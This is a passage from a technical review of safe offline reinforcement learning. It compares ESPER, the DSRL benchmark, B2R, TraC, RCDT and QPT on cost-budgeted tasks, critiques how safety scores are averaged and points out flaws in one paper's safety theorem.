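For the problem of luck, Paster and colleagues propose to label each run with the average reward of runs that behaved the same way. Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. A network sorts the logged runs into clusters. Training favours clusters that help to predict the driver's actions, and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next state.
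2. Another network learns the average reward of each cluster.
3. A transformer trains as usual, but with these averages in place of the actual return-to-go.

In the two-route log, the penalty discourages a cluster of lucky B runs, because membership in it would show that the yard was empty. One cluster for A and one for B would not show this. ESPER averages only reward, but if costs were averaged in the same way, every B run would be labelled (10, 20) and every A run (5, 5), so no run would match a request for (10, 0). The manager still could not see from the average that B sometimes makes 40 contacts.

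Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gamble and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column, and half the logged games came from a player who used only that column. In a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the player scored 1 for building a tile of 128. The best possible average is 1 in each task:

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
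|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's score of 0.80 in Connect Four is probably too high, because the paper's text gives a score of at most 0.2 and a simpler network trained on the same requests scored 0.24. In the game 2048, using all five million logged steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the decision transformer, which fits the argument that more data cannot remove the effect of luck.

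ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of what the environment does next, and its competing training objectives are sensitive to their settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) adds that ESPER does not account for random rewards and can blend two very different behaviours with the same average. The paper instead proposes conditioning on a learned summary of the future, designed to leave out whatever the agent cannot control.

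*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between what counts as success in the log and what the user wants on average. When the two agree, imitating successful runs improves on the logged behaviour. Suppose success means at most 10 contacts in a run, and the manager cares only about how often runs succeed. With the two routes equally common in the log, 75% of logged runs succeed. Imitating the successful ones, as the earlier BC-Safe clone does, means taking A two times in three. This raises the success rate to 83%, though always taking A would raise it to 100%. This definition of success also counts a run with 11 contacts as no better than one with 40.

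### A test with adjustable randomness

Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmark tasks, such as simulated locomotion and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem of luck. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) uses a simulated mobile phone network with adjustable randomness. The policy sets how strong a signal a user needs before connecting to each of three base stations, and the reward depends on the data rates of five users. The randomness comes from the users' movements. A harder version adds fading, which makes signal strength fluctuate, so the reward for the same action is random.

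They compared CQL, the decision transformer and a version of the transformer guided by a critic that predicts average reward. Half of the log came from an expert policy and half from a mediocre one. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert:

| Setting | Decision transformer | With critic | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited movement | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Free movement | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
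| Free movement, half the expert runs removed | 59.9 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Free movement and fading | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

Each score is an average over 30 runs, with standard deviations of around 50 under free movement and 65 with fading. The 3-point gap between CQL and the decision transformer under free movement is well within the noise. With fading, the gap is 46 points, nearly three standard errors, and the critic closes most of it.

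With half of the expert runs removed, the decision transformer scored 59.9. Removing half of the mediocre runs as well brought it back up to 73.2. Helson and colleagues suggest that with few expert runs left, the network learns too much from lucky mediocre runs. That fits the theory, although the 13-point difference could also be noise.

The simulator has no cost, so the test gives no direct evidence about budgets. The plain decision transformer did worst under fading, which is also the closest parallel to the yard on route B, where the same action can lead to 0 contacts or 40.

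## The DSRL benchmark and how to read its scores

Most researchers use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) to compare methods on cost budgets. Liu and colleagues released it in 2023 and described it again in a 2024 journal paper. It supplies 38 tasks, a log for each task, and simulators for testing the finished policies. Many of the scores in earlier sections come from it.

### Where the logs come from

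| Simulator | Tasks | Logged episodes | Longest episodes (steps) | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | about 52,000 | 500–1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | about 15,000 | 100–500 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

In 16 of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a simple robot or a car must reach goals, press buttons, push a box or follow a circle while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a walking, hopping or swimming robot must stay within a speed limit. The Bullet tasks include the running and circling tasks from the original CDT experiments. MetaDrive simulates road traffic, and its car incurs a cost for colliding, leaving the road or speeding.

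For the first two simulators, the team trained several online safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded episodes during training. It also kept the policies' actions partly random so that the episodes would vary. The MetaDrive logs come from a rule-based driver model set to different levels of aggressiveness. A filter then thinned out the episodes wherever many had a similar total reward and cost.

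The filter can greatly change the mix of runs in a log. Suppose 900 of the delivery robot's 1,000 runs earned about 50 with about 5 contacts, and the other 100 ranged from very slow to very reckless. If the filter keeps only 50 of the 900 similar runs and all 100 of the others, the unusual runs go from a tenth of the log to two-thirds.

A cautious operator's log would consist mostly of runs like those 900, with few violations and little variety. The manager would never let someone make 80 contacts to find out how much faster the robot could go. DSRL's logs contain many examples of harm for a cost critic to learn from and, like the logs in the original CDT tests, cover a wide range of costs. They also contain good runs at strict limits, because the algorithms that produced them were sometimes training to meet those limits.

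Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that episodes over the budget often outnumber those within it, so a method that imitates the logged behavior closely will tend to be unsafe. In this respect, the logs are harder to learn from than a cautious operator's.

The same cost limit can be strict on one task and loose on another. On the Bullet task where a car runs between boundaries, the highest cost of any logged episode was 40. The loosest limit is also 40, so every logged episode is within it. On the harder of Safety-Gymnasium's two circling tasks for a car, the highest cost was 400, five times the loosest limit of 80.

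### The first comparison

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods at three budgets per task, with three training runs (seeds) and 20 episodes for each combination. Each task's score therefore averages 180 episodes. The cells give normalised reward and then normalised cost, averaged over tasks, and the last column counts the tasks with a normalised cost below 1:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget (of 38) |
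|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the whole log | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

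BC-Safe kept to the budget on ten more tasks than CDT and did better by the benchmark's own ranking, which puts safety first. CDT usually earned more reward. Liu and colleagues describe it as the more balanced method, which is fair if a small overshoot is tolerable.

CDT exceeded the cost limit on all eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks about reaching goals or pressing buttons, but stayed within it on all five speed-limit tasks. The goal and button tasks start from random positions, whereas the speed-limit tasks are largely deterministic. A random start sometimes leaves a clear path to the goal, so even a careless logged run can earn a high reward at no cost. CDT then learns to imitate that run, as it did with the lucky runs on route B. Liu and colleagues also attribute CDT's difficulty to randomness, although the two groups of tasks differ in other ways.

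CPQ was safe on 20 tasks, but this is less impressive because its reward was below 0.05 on 14 of them, including all nine driving tasks. On the speed-limit task for the four-legged Ant, its cost was zero and its reward was −1.01, far below the lowest recorded reward. But on the harder button task for a car, its cost was 12.5 times the cost limit.

Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to errors in estimated cost, since underestimates lead to policies that exceed the cost limit and overestimates lead to policies that are too conservative. This fits what other teams found when they measured cost critics directly, but the benchmark paper reports no such measurements. CPQ's hard filter and its detector of unfamiliar actions could also be responsible. The detector has to handle larger states in MetaDrive, where each state consists of 261 numbers, compared with at most 88 in the other simulators.

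Results can also differ between tasks with almost identical rules, such as the car-circling tasks in the two robot simulators. CPQ's normalised cost was 0.33 in the Bullet version, but 2.29 and 2.69 in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. CDT's rose from 0.95 to 1.73 and 2.53. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps make learning harder. Designers of real robots also choose the length of the time steps, so a good score at one length may not carry over to another.

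### Averages over different sets of tasks

Papers often quote only the average for each simulator, and that average depends on which tasks the authors include. The first version of the paper by Liu and colleagues printed averages over 15 selected Safety-Gymnasium tasks in its main text, and Koirala and colleagues selected 11. The scores on the individual tasks are the same in all three papers:

| Safety-Gymnasium tasks | BC-Safe | CDT | CPQ |
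|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.27 / 2.79 |
| First version's 15 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.36 / 3.15 |
| Koirala and colleagues' 11 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 3.48 |

CDT is unsafe in the first two rows and safe in the third, although its policies are the same in all three. In MetaDrive, BC-Safe's average cost is 1.20 over the three tasks in the first version's main text and 0.58 over all nine, because one hard task with a cost of 3.25 has more weight in the smaller average.

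Average reward is misleading when it includes reward earned by exceeding the cost limit. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, note that CDT's average reward of 0.42 on MetaDrive depends heavily on two tasks on which it was unsafe. Without those tasks, the average falls to 0.29.

Their own method, TraC, sorts logged episodes into desirable and undesirable ones, then trains a policy to make the desirable episodes more likely, and the undesirable ones less likely, than they would be under a policy cloned from the whole log. TraC's average cost in Safety-Gymnasium was 0.92 times the budget, so it counts as safe there, but on four of the 21 tasks its cost was 1.85 to 3.21 times the budget. The number of safe tasks, 34 of 38 across all the simulators, is more informative than the three averages.

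### Smaller logs and false "lucky" runs

DSRL also includes filters that make a log worse in controlled ways. When Liu and colleagues trained on only part of each log, most methods incurred more cost. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were particularly sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT's results changed little. This is useful for anyone with a small log, although the thinned logs still came from the same mixture of cautious and reckless policies.

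In another test, the team removed the higher-reward half of the low-cost episodes, so that high rewards came mainly with high costs. On the Bullet tasks, the learned policies then tended to collect more reward and violate the cost limit more. Removing the higher-reward half of the high-cost episodes generally made the policies safer. A dataset in which unsafe episodes have the highest rewards is therefore risky to learn from, even if it contains many safe episodes.

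The last filter falsifies the record. It takes 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost episodes and relabels them as "lucky", with a high reward and a cost below the budget. Several methods got much worse. CPQ's reward in Safety-Gymnasium fell substantially while its cost rose. (The main text of the first version printed an incorrect plot of this test, which its appendix corrects.)

In a real log, such labels could come from a broken contact sensor. Even a small proportion of them matters when most runs are unsafe. Suppose 800 of 1,000 runs exceeded the budget, and the sensor failed in a tenth of them. BC-Safe's filter would keep the 200 safe runs along with 80 unsafe ones, so 29% of its training runs would be unsafe.

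### What "safe" means in the scores

Liu and colleagues' first requirement is that a policy must not violate any safety constraint. The scoring is much more lenient, because a policy counts as safe on a task if its normalised cost, averaged over the three budgets, is below 1.

Suppose a method produces average costs of 14, 12 and 12 when the budgets are 10, 20 and 40. The normalised costs are 1.4, 0.6 and 0.3, which average about 0.77, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest budget by 40%. Similarly, CAPS was safe on 34 tasks by this average but on only 18 at the strictest budgets. Later reports of 35 or 38 safe tasks also use averages.

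The rule is especially generous to a method that ignores the budget. Such a policy has the same average cost C in all three tests, so its score is

(C/10 + C/20 + C/40) / 3 = C/17.1

A policy that incurs the same cost under every budget counts as safe at up to 17 per episode when its normalized cost is averaged over budgets of 10, 20 and 40. With Safety-Gymnasium's budgets of 20, 40 and 80, it counts as safe at up to 34.

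LSPC, a method from Koirala and colleagues, trains a generative model to favour low-cost actions, then trains a second network to find the most rewarding action that the model can produce from a restricted range of codes. Neither step uses the budget. The reward-seeking version had a cost score below 1 on all 28 tasks in their comparison, but on two of them it exceeded the strictest budget. Its score of 0.62 on the harder box-pushing task for a car corresponds to a cost of about 21, slightly over the budget of 20, and its 0.60 on the drone's circling task corresponds to about 10.3, over a budget of 10. By the same calculation, it met even the strictest budget on the other 26 tasks, which the rule did not require.

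Single episodes are harder to judge, because the benchmark's results table gives standard deviations but not the proportion of episodes that exceeded the budget. For BC-Safe on Ant's circling task, the mean normalised cost is 0.96, with a standard deviation of 2.67. If the standard deviation was calculated over all 180 episodes, as stated in the caption, at least one episode must have had a cost more than eight times its budget.

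Some of the printed deviations can't be right, though. A policy cloned from the whole log doesn't depend on the budget, so its normalised cost should be about four times as high at a budget of 10 as at 40. In the table, such a policy has a cost of 2.82 on one driving task with a standard deviation of 0.00, but the differences between the three budgets alone should produce a deviation of about 1.5.

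Twenty episodes per policy would also be too few to show that violations are rare. If the delivery robot's policy exceeded its budget in 14% of episodes, or about one run in seven, it would still have about a 5% chance of staying within budget in all 20 test episodes.

### Choosing settings without a simulator

Every method here has settings, such as the weight on unfamiliar actions or the size of a network. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by running the learned policies in the simulator. They first removed the cost limit and adjusted the basic settings until each method could do the task. Then they set a cost limit of 40, tried a grid of safety settings and kept the best combination. Finally, they tuned the settings specific to each method.

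They say they wanted to measure the methods at their best, and that tuning without a simulator was outside the paper's scope. They also scored the final policy rather than the best one seen during training, which removes one source of inflated scores. But 40 is the loosest budget for the Bullet and driving tasks, so the settings may work less well under strict budgets.

Other teams, including CORSDICE's, also relied on information that an offline user would lack. Koirala and colleagues restricted LSPC's codes to a range of 0.25 in most tests, but widened it to 0.6 on seven of the eight Bullet tasks to compete better on reward, since the method's cost was below the limit. An offline user couldn't know that without test runs. TraC treats the highest-reward quarter of the safe episodes as desirable in MetaDrive and the highest-reward half elsewhere, and the paper doesn't clearly explain how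 the team chose these fractions.

The delivery robot's manager can't choose among 50 policies by running each one in the corridor and counting how many people it hits. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) observes that most offline papers avoid this problem by reporting results for their best settings, and that estimating a policy's performance from a log is known to be hard. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirmed in large-scale tests that results depend heavily on the settings, but also found that a log can be enough to rank policies reliably, given a suitable learning algorithm and method of estimating values.

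A good ranking is enough to choose a policy by reward, but keeping to a budget also requires the cost estimate to fall on the correct side of κ. Trying more settings makes a mistake more likely. Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true cost of 12, the budget is 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to be within budget, and there is an 82% chance that at least one will. Any policy that passes is still over budget, because its cost was underestimated. An upper bound on cost, like COptiDICE's, would reduce this risk, but it would need to allow for the number of policies tried.

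A few real runs could help. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) starts with estimates from the logged data, then chooses which policies to run and uses each result to update its estimates for similar policies. It leaves safety to a controller in the hardware, which would stop an unsafe run early, giving that policy a low reward. The controller could stop the robot before a hard collision, but it wouldn't detect that a policy averages 11 contacts instead of 10. As a possible remedy, the paper suggests a search method that handles constraints.

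*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) includes safety constraints, on small problems with a finite number of states. One experiment tuned the settings on a single problem and then used them unchanged on 100 random ones. Both of the paper's methods consistently met their constraints, while a simpler baseline broke most of them at every log size. One of the two methods combines a statistical test with an estimate of performance from the log. An operator could similarly tune the settings in a rough simulator and then use them to train on the real log. How well this works would depend on how closely the simulator resembles the building, and the 100 random problems were probably more like each other than a rough simulator is like a real building.

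## Boundary-to-Region training and the budget as a ceiling

CDT takes a cost target as an input, yet it exceeded the budget on 17 of the benchmark's 38 tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to CDT feeding in its reward and cost targets as the same kind of token and learning to match both. A requested reward is something to approach. If the manager asks for 80, 75 is a decent result and 85 is better. A cost budget is a ceiling, so with κ = 10 a run with 4 contacts is fine and a run with 11 is not.

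Matching wastes most of the safe data. Suppose 400 of the delivery robot's 1,000 logged runs stayed within 10 contacts, but only 15 of those made 9 or 10. When asked for 10 contacts, the policy has only 15 close examples to learn from. The other 385 safe runs are labelled with lower costs, even if some earned more reward. Su and colleagues say that episodes ending near the budget are scarce in the logs. In a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10, they trained one policy only on runs at the limit. It kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit, while a policy that also learned from slower runs held a steady speed below it.

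This account of CDT leaves out its relabelling, which already raises the cost labels of good safe runs to match a request. But CDT relabels only runs near the Pareto frontier, and only for requested rewards that no logged run earned at that cost. Su and colleagues' method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), raises the cost labels of every safe run and keeps the reward labels unchanged.

### The shift

B2R has four steps:

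1. Delete every episode whose total cost C(τ) exceeds κ.
2. Add κ − C(τ) to every cost-to-go label in each remaining episode, so that the labels start at κ.
3. Mark the order of the tokens with rotary position embeddings. These rotate each token's internal vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so that a comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.
4. Train a transformer to imitate the logged actions.

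At run time, the user sets a reward target and a cost label of κ. As in CDT, the program then subtracts each reward from the target and each cost from the label as they arrive.

For an episode with a total cost of 4 and κ = 10, the shift adds 6 to every label. Su and colleagues also tried other ways of making the labels start at κ. One multiplies them all by κ/C(τ), here 2.5, and another spreads the extra 6 evenly over the steps. If half of the contacts come in the first half of the run, the labels are:

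| Point in the run | Original | Shifted | Multiplied | Spread evenly | Countdown at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Halfway, after 2 contacts | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| End, after 4 contacts | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the shift matches the countdown that the network will receive in use, and it gave the best balance of reward and cost on nine tasks. Multiplying sometimes earned more reward, but it broke the limit more often and is undefined for a run without contacts. All the variants, including one that adds the extra cost at random steps, did better than leaving the labels unchanged, so starting the labels at κ seems to matter more than exactly how they change afterwards.

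The shift also changes what the label means. An original cost-to-go label is C(τ) minus the cost so far. Adding κ − C(τ) leaves κ minus the cost so far, so B2R's cost token is the remaining budget and does not depend on the trajectory's future costs.

The token is still useful because the filter keeps only runs with at most 10 contacts. If one of those runs had 8 contacts by the time it reached the lobby, it had at most 2 more. When the robot arrives in the lobby with a label of 2, B2R imitates the drivers of such runs. BC-Safe doesn't track the remaining budget, so it would also imitate drivers who arrived with no contacts and then made 6.

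### Scores and failures

B2R's average cost was within budget on 35 of the 38 tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium, it averaged a reward of 0.42 and a normalised cost of 0.73, against CDT's 0.54 and 1.06, so its reward was about a fifth lower. On the driving tasks, it earned more reward than CDT (0.72 against 0.42) at a lower cost (0.62 against 0.80).

Boundary-to-Region exceeded the cost budget on Safety-Gymnasium's two circling tasks for a car, with costs of 2.14 and 1.90 times the budget, and on the Bullet circling task for the four-legged Ant, with 1.36 times. Su and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which high rewards come with high-cost actions and few runs show the precise control needed near the boundary. BC-Safe stayed just within the budget on the Ant task, at 0.96 times.

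Giving CDT a cost target below the real limit might prevent its overshoots. Su and colleagues tried this on four tasks, with targets at 70%, 80% and 90% of the budget. On two of them, CDT did about as well as B2R. On a hard driving task, it stayed within budget but got at most half of B2R's reward. On a medium driving task, its cost was still 1.85 times the budget with the 70% target, compared with 0.63 times for B2R. However, CDT's results on that task are erratic: with the target set to the full budget, its cost was 1.92 times the budget in this test and 0.75 times in the main comparison.

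### How far B2R goes beyond BC-Safe

B2R starts from the same filtered log as BC-Safe and adds a reward target, the remaining budget as an input and a transformer that reads several recent steps. BC-Safe kept to the budget on 31 of 38 tasks. B2R kept to it on five of the other seven, but exceeded it on the Ant task, where BC-Safe had not. B2R's larger advantage is in reward, especially on the driving tasks, where BC-Safe earned only 0.18.

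The shift probably contributes little to the extra reward. When Su and colleagues removed it, reward stayed the same on the nine tasks they tested, while cost rose on nearly all of them and often exceeded the limit. TraC, which uses neither a reward target nor a cost label, earned 0.53 on the driving tasks by favouring safe runs with high rewards. B2R's reward target presumably has a similar effect.

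It is harder to judge how much the shift lowers cost. The version without it still starts with a cost label of κ, which few of its training runs share, so it has the same mismatch that the shift repairs. A fairer control would drop the cost label altogether, but none of the ablations does that. On Ant's speed-limit task, B2R without the shift broke the limit, yet CDT, which lacks both the shift and the filter, had a normalised cost of only 0.39. CDT's own relabelling may explain the difference. Removing the filter also raised B2R's cost, and replacing the rotary embeddings with ordinary ones made both reward and cost worse on several tasks.

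A reward target can also make B2R less safe than BC-Safe. In the example of the robot's two routes, A is steady, while B earns a reward of 10 but makes either no contacts or 40. The filter keeps only the half of the B runs with no contacts, and the shift raises their cost labels from 0 to 10. If the manager then asks for a reward of 10, only B runs match, so B2R always takes B and averages 20 contacts. BC-Safe's clone took B a third of the time and averaged 10 contacts.

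B2R also can't use the good parts of unsafe runs. The best route to the last door was split between two logged runs that made 22 and 15 contacts, so the filter would delete both.

### One budget per model

The filter and the shift both depend on κ, so B2R loses much of CDT's ability to adapt to a new limit. If the manager cuts the limit from 10 to 5 while a school visits, the team has to retrain the model, which takes about two hours per task on a desktop graphics card. The team can't just start the old model with a label of 5, because in training that label appears only after a run has made 5 contacts, never at the depot. A label of 15 doesn't appear in training at all.

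Su and colleagues suggest extending the method to several budgets by filtering and shifting the log once for each budget, merging the results and training one model on all of them. With budgets of 10, 20 and 40, the run with 4 contacts appears three times, with labels starting at 10, 20 and 40. On three tasks this model did about as well as separate models for each budget. The test covered only the budgets used in training, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a budget of 15. On one driving task, both approaches exceeded the budget at κ = 20. The combined model's cost was 1.12 times the budget, and the separate model's was 1.08 times. Both count as safe when averaged over the three budgets.

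Strict budgets also leave less data after filtering. With κ = 10, Su and colleagues retrained B2R on random subsets of the safe runs for four tasks. It stayed within budget on three tasks with 20% of the runs and on two with 5%. On the medium driving task, the cost was 0.33 times the budget with 5% of the runs, 2.57 times with 20% and 0.09 times with 50%, which looks more like chance than the "graceful degradation" they describe.

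At the tight budgets that Zheng and colleagues used for FISOR, B2R earned more reward than FISOR, but its cost was closer to the limit. On a task where a ball rolls in a circle, B2R earned a reward of 0.60 with a cost of 0.98 times the budget, while FISOR earned 0.34 with zero cost.

### A theorem with half its margin

The paper's safety theorem rests on two assumptions. The policy's planned cost for an episode is at most κ − δ/2, where δ is a safety margin, and the error in predicting the cost of a step is at most σ. For episodes of H steps with σH below δ, the theorem states that

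E[C(τ)] ≤ κ − (δ − σH)

The assumptions don't yield this bound. Adding the largest total error, σH, to the largest planned cost gives

E[C(τ)] ≤ κ − δ/2 + σH

With κ = 10, δ = 4 and σH = 3, the printed bound is 9 contacts, but the assumptions allow 11. To keep the average within budget, σH has to be below δ/2.

The proof in the appendix makes the stricter assumption that every training episode costs at most κ − δ. B2R's filter does not enforce this, since it keeps episodes that cost up to κ. The proof still uses the half margin for the planned cost. For single episodes, it shows only that the cost is at most κ + δ/2 with a certain probability, but then states the same probability for a cost of at most κ.

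A corrected version of the argument would limit the chance of exceeding the budget to

exp( −(δ/2 − σH)² / (2H × c_max²) )

where c_max is the largest cost of one step. For 100 steps, c_max = 1, a planned cost of 5 against a budget of 10, and no prediction error at all, this comes to 88%. So even the repaired theorem would promise very little. Nor is it clear how anyone would measure σ, because B2R's network predicts actions and never predicts a cost.

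A second theorem states that B2R achieves at least as much reward as training only on runs near the budget. The proof compares the best run in each training set. B2R's larger set naturally contains a run at least as good, but this doesn't establish that the trained policy will match it.

### TraC: unsafe runs as examples to avoid

B2R deletes the unsafe runs, although they contain information about what goes wrong. TraC, the trajectory classifier of Gong and colleagues, trains on them too. It scores each run by how much more likely the new policy π is to take the run's actions than the reference policy π_ref, a clone of the whole log:

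ψ(τ) = α × the sum over steps of γᵗ × log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

A sigmoid function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the run is desirable. Training pushes this number towards 1 for desirable runs and towards 0 for undesirable ones, as in any two-way classifier, but the policy is the only network it adjusts. For a run of 100 steps, with α = 0.2 and no discounting, if the new policy makes each logged action 5% more likely than the clone does, the score is about 0.98 and the probability 0.73. If it makes each action 5% less likely, the probability is 0.26.

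Directly lowering the log-probability of bad runs would be unstable, because a logarithm can fall without limit. The sigmoid flattens out, so once a bad run is unlikely enough, training barely lowers its probability further.

Desirable runs are safe runs with high rewards, and the best of them get the most weight. Unsafe runs are undesirable and all get the same weight, so a run with 11 contacts counts as much as one with 40. In Safety-Gymnasium, the lower-reward half of the safe runs is also treated as undesirable.

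TraC labels each run as a whole, which is crude. With the logged run that crossed the building at record speed but made 14 contacts in one crowded lobby, it pushes the policy away from the fast corridor driving as well as the behaviour in the lobby. If safe runs drove the corridors in the same way, learning from them partly offsets the push away from that driving.

In an ablation on three tasks, training on undesirable runs alone gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs. Training on desirable runs alone worked fairly well, and training on both worked best. When Gong and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a uniform distribution, the normalised cost on Ant's circling task rose from 0.98 to 4.73, but the change had little effect on the other seven Bullet tasks.

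### RCDT: a cost penalty inside the sequence model

Bai and colleagues keep CDT's original tokens, so one model can still take different budgets. Their method, RCDT, minimises

−W(τ) × log π(a | tokens) − η × Q_r(s, a′) + λ × Q_c(s, a′)

Here a is the logged action, a′ is an action drawn from the policy, and Q_r and Q_c are the reward and cost critics. The first term is imitation, with a weight for each run:

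W(τ) = exp(α × R(τ)) × sigmoid( g × (c_lim − C(τ)) )

The constants α and g set how strongly reward and cost affect the weight, and c_lim is a reference cost. With α = 0.02, g = 0.5 and c_lim = 10, a run with a reward of 60 and 7 contacts gets a weight of 2.7. A run with a reward of 80 and 12 contacts gets 1.3, and one with 90 and 25 contacts gets 0.003. The weighting is a soft version of BC-Safe's filter in which runs slightly over the limit still contribute.

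The multiplier λ depends on whether the average of Q_c exceeds a fixed reference κ. This test is lenient because Q_c predicts only the cost still to come, and Bai and colleagues average it over steps from all parts of the logged runs. If a policy makes 14 contacts per run, spread evenly, the average cost still to come is about 7. With κ = 10, λ would fall although the policy is over budget. Bai and colleagues accurately describe κ as a reference level for training rather than a hard limit. The actual budget enters through the cost token.

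The ablations cover three speed-limit tasks. On the swimming robot, adding the cost penalty lowered RCDT's normalised cost from 0.82 to 0.46 at the same reward. CDT and every version of RCDT were already within budget on all three tasks, so these tests don't establish that the penalty can make an unsafe policy safe.

Bai and colleagues leave out the benchmark's four button tasks, all of which CDT had failed, and do not compare RCDT with B2R. The table below therefore recalculates the published scores for the other 34 tasks. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average normalised cost:

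| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (17) | Bullet (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within budget (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 28 |
| CDT, original benchmark | 0.58 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| CDT, rerun for RCDT | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 23 |
| TraC | 0.46 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 30 |
| B2R | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 31 |
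| RCDT | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 29 |

The TraC row uses the scores from the TraC paper. Su and colleagues' table lists a lower score for TraC on MetaDrive, 0.35 at a cost of 0.05, which makes B2R's lead there look about twice as large.

RCDT was safe on slightly fewer tasks than TraC and B2R, but it used one model for all three budgets, while they trained a new one for each. On six of its 29 safe tasks, its average cost was close to the limit, between 0.98 and 0.99 times the budget, or 0.96 at the lowest, so a small change in conditions could push it over the budget.

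How much RCDT improves on CDT depends on which CDT scores are used. In Safety-Gymnasium, RCDT has higher reward and lower cost than the rerun of CDT. Its averages there are nearly identical to CDT's original benchmark averages, but it is safe on 13 of the 17 tasks, compared with 9 for CDT. The gain on the driving tasks is large against either set of scores. None of these methods kept to the budget on either of Safety-Gymnasium's circling tasks for a car.

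## The Q-learning Penalized Transformer

Like RCDT, the Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) adds a reward critic and a cost critic to a transformer's training, but it also uses the critics at run time to reject actions whose estimated cost is too high. Hu and colleagues presented it in September 2026 in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. With a budget of 10, its average cost was within budget on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark, including the two Safety-Gymnasium car-circling tasks on which B2R, TraC and RCDT all went over budget.

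### A fixed price on cost

QPT's transformer reads the same tokens as CDT. Training minimises the average over the log of

‖a − a′‖² − α₁ × Q_r(s, a′) + α₂ × Q_c(s, a′)

where a is the logged action and a′ is the transformer's action. The squared term is imitation. The other two terms move a′ towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost. As Bai and colleagues explain, RCDT's critic term comes from the Q-value regularized transformer, an earlier method for tasks with only a reward, and QPT builds on the same method.

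Each weight is a constant divided by the average size of the critic's estimates on the log, so α₁ = η₁ / average |Q_r| and α₂ = η₂ / average |Q_c|. The price of one contact, in units of reward, is therefore

α₂ / α₁ = (η₂ / η₁) × average |Q_r| / average |Q_c|

Suppose η₁ and η₂ are equal and the average estimates are 40 for reward and 5 for cost. One contact counts as much as 8 units of reward. If the log records more reckless behavior and the average cost estimate is 20, a contact counts as much as 2 units. Each contact therefore counts for less when contacts are more common, unless someone raises η₂ to compensate.

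The budget κ does not appear in the loss, and no multiplier increases the cost penalty when the policy exceeds the budget. One trained model can therefore be used with several budgets, but the critic terms don't enforce any particular one.

QPT keeps CDT's relabelling for targets that cannot be met, but replaces the stochastic policy with one that outputs a single action for each set of targets. The deterministic version of CDT went far over the cost limit, so QPT relies on its critics to avoid this.

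### One decision with three candidates

A CDT user has to choose a reward target, usually by trial and error. QPT instead adds random noise to a standard reward target at every step to produce 50 versions, and the transformer generates an action for each. The method also allows the cost target to vary, but Hu and colleagues hold it fixed. QPT then discards every action whose Q_c exceeds the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest Q_r among the rest.

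Suppose the delivery robot has made 6 of its 10 permitted contacts when it reaches the lobby, and the program uses three reward targets:

| Reward target | Proposed action | Q_r | Q_c | Within the remaining 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
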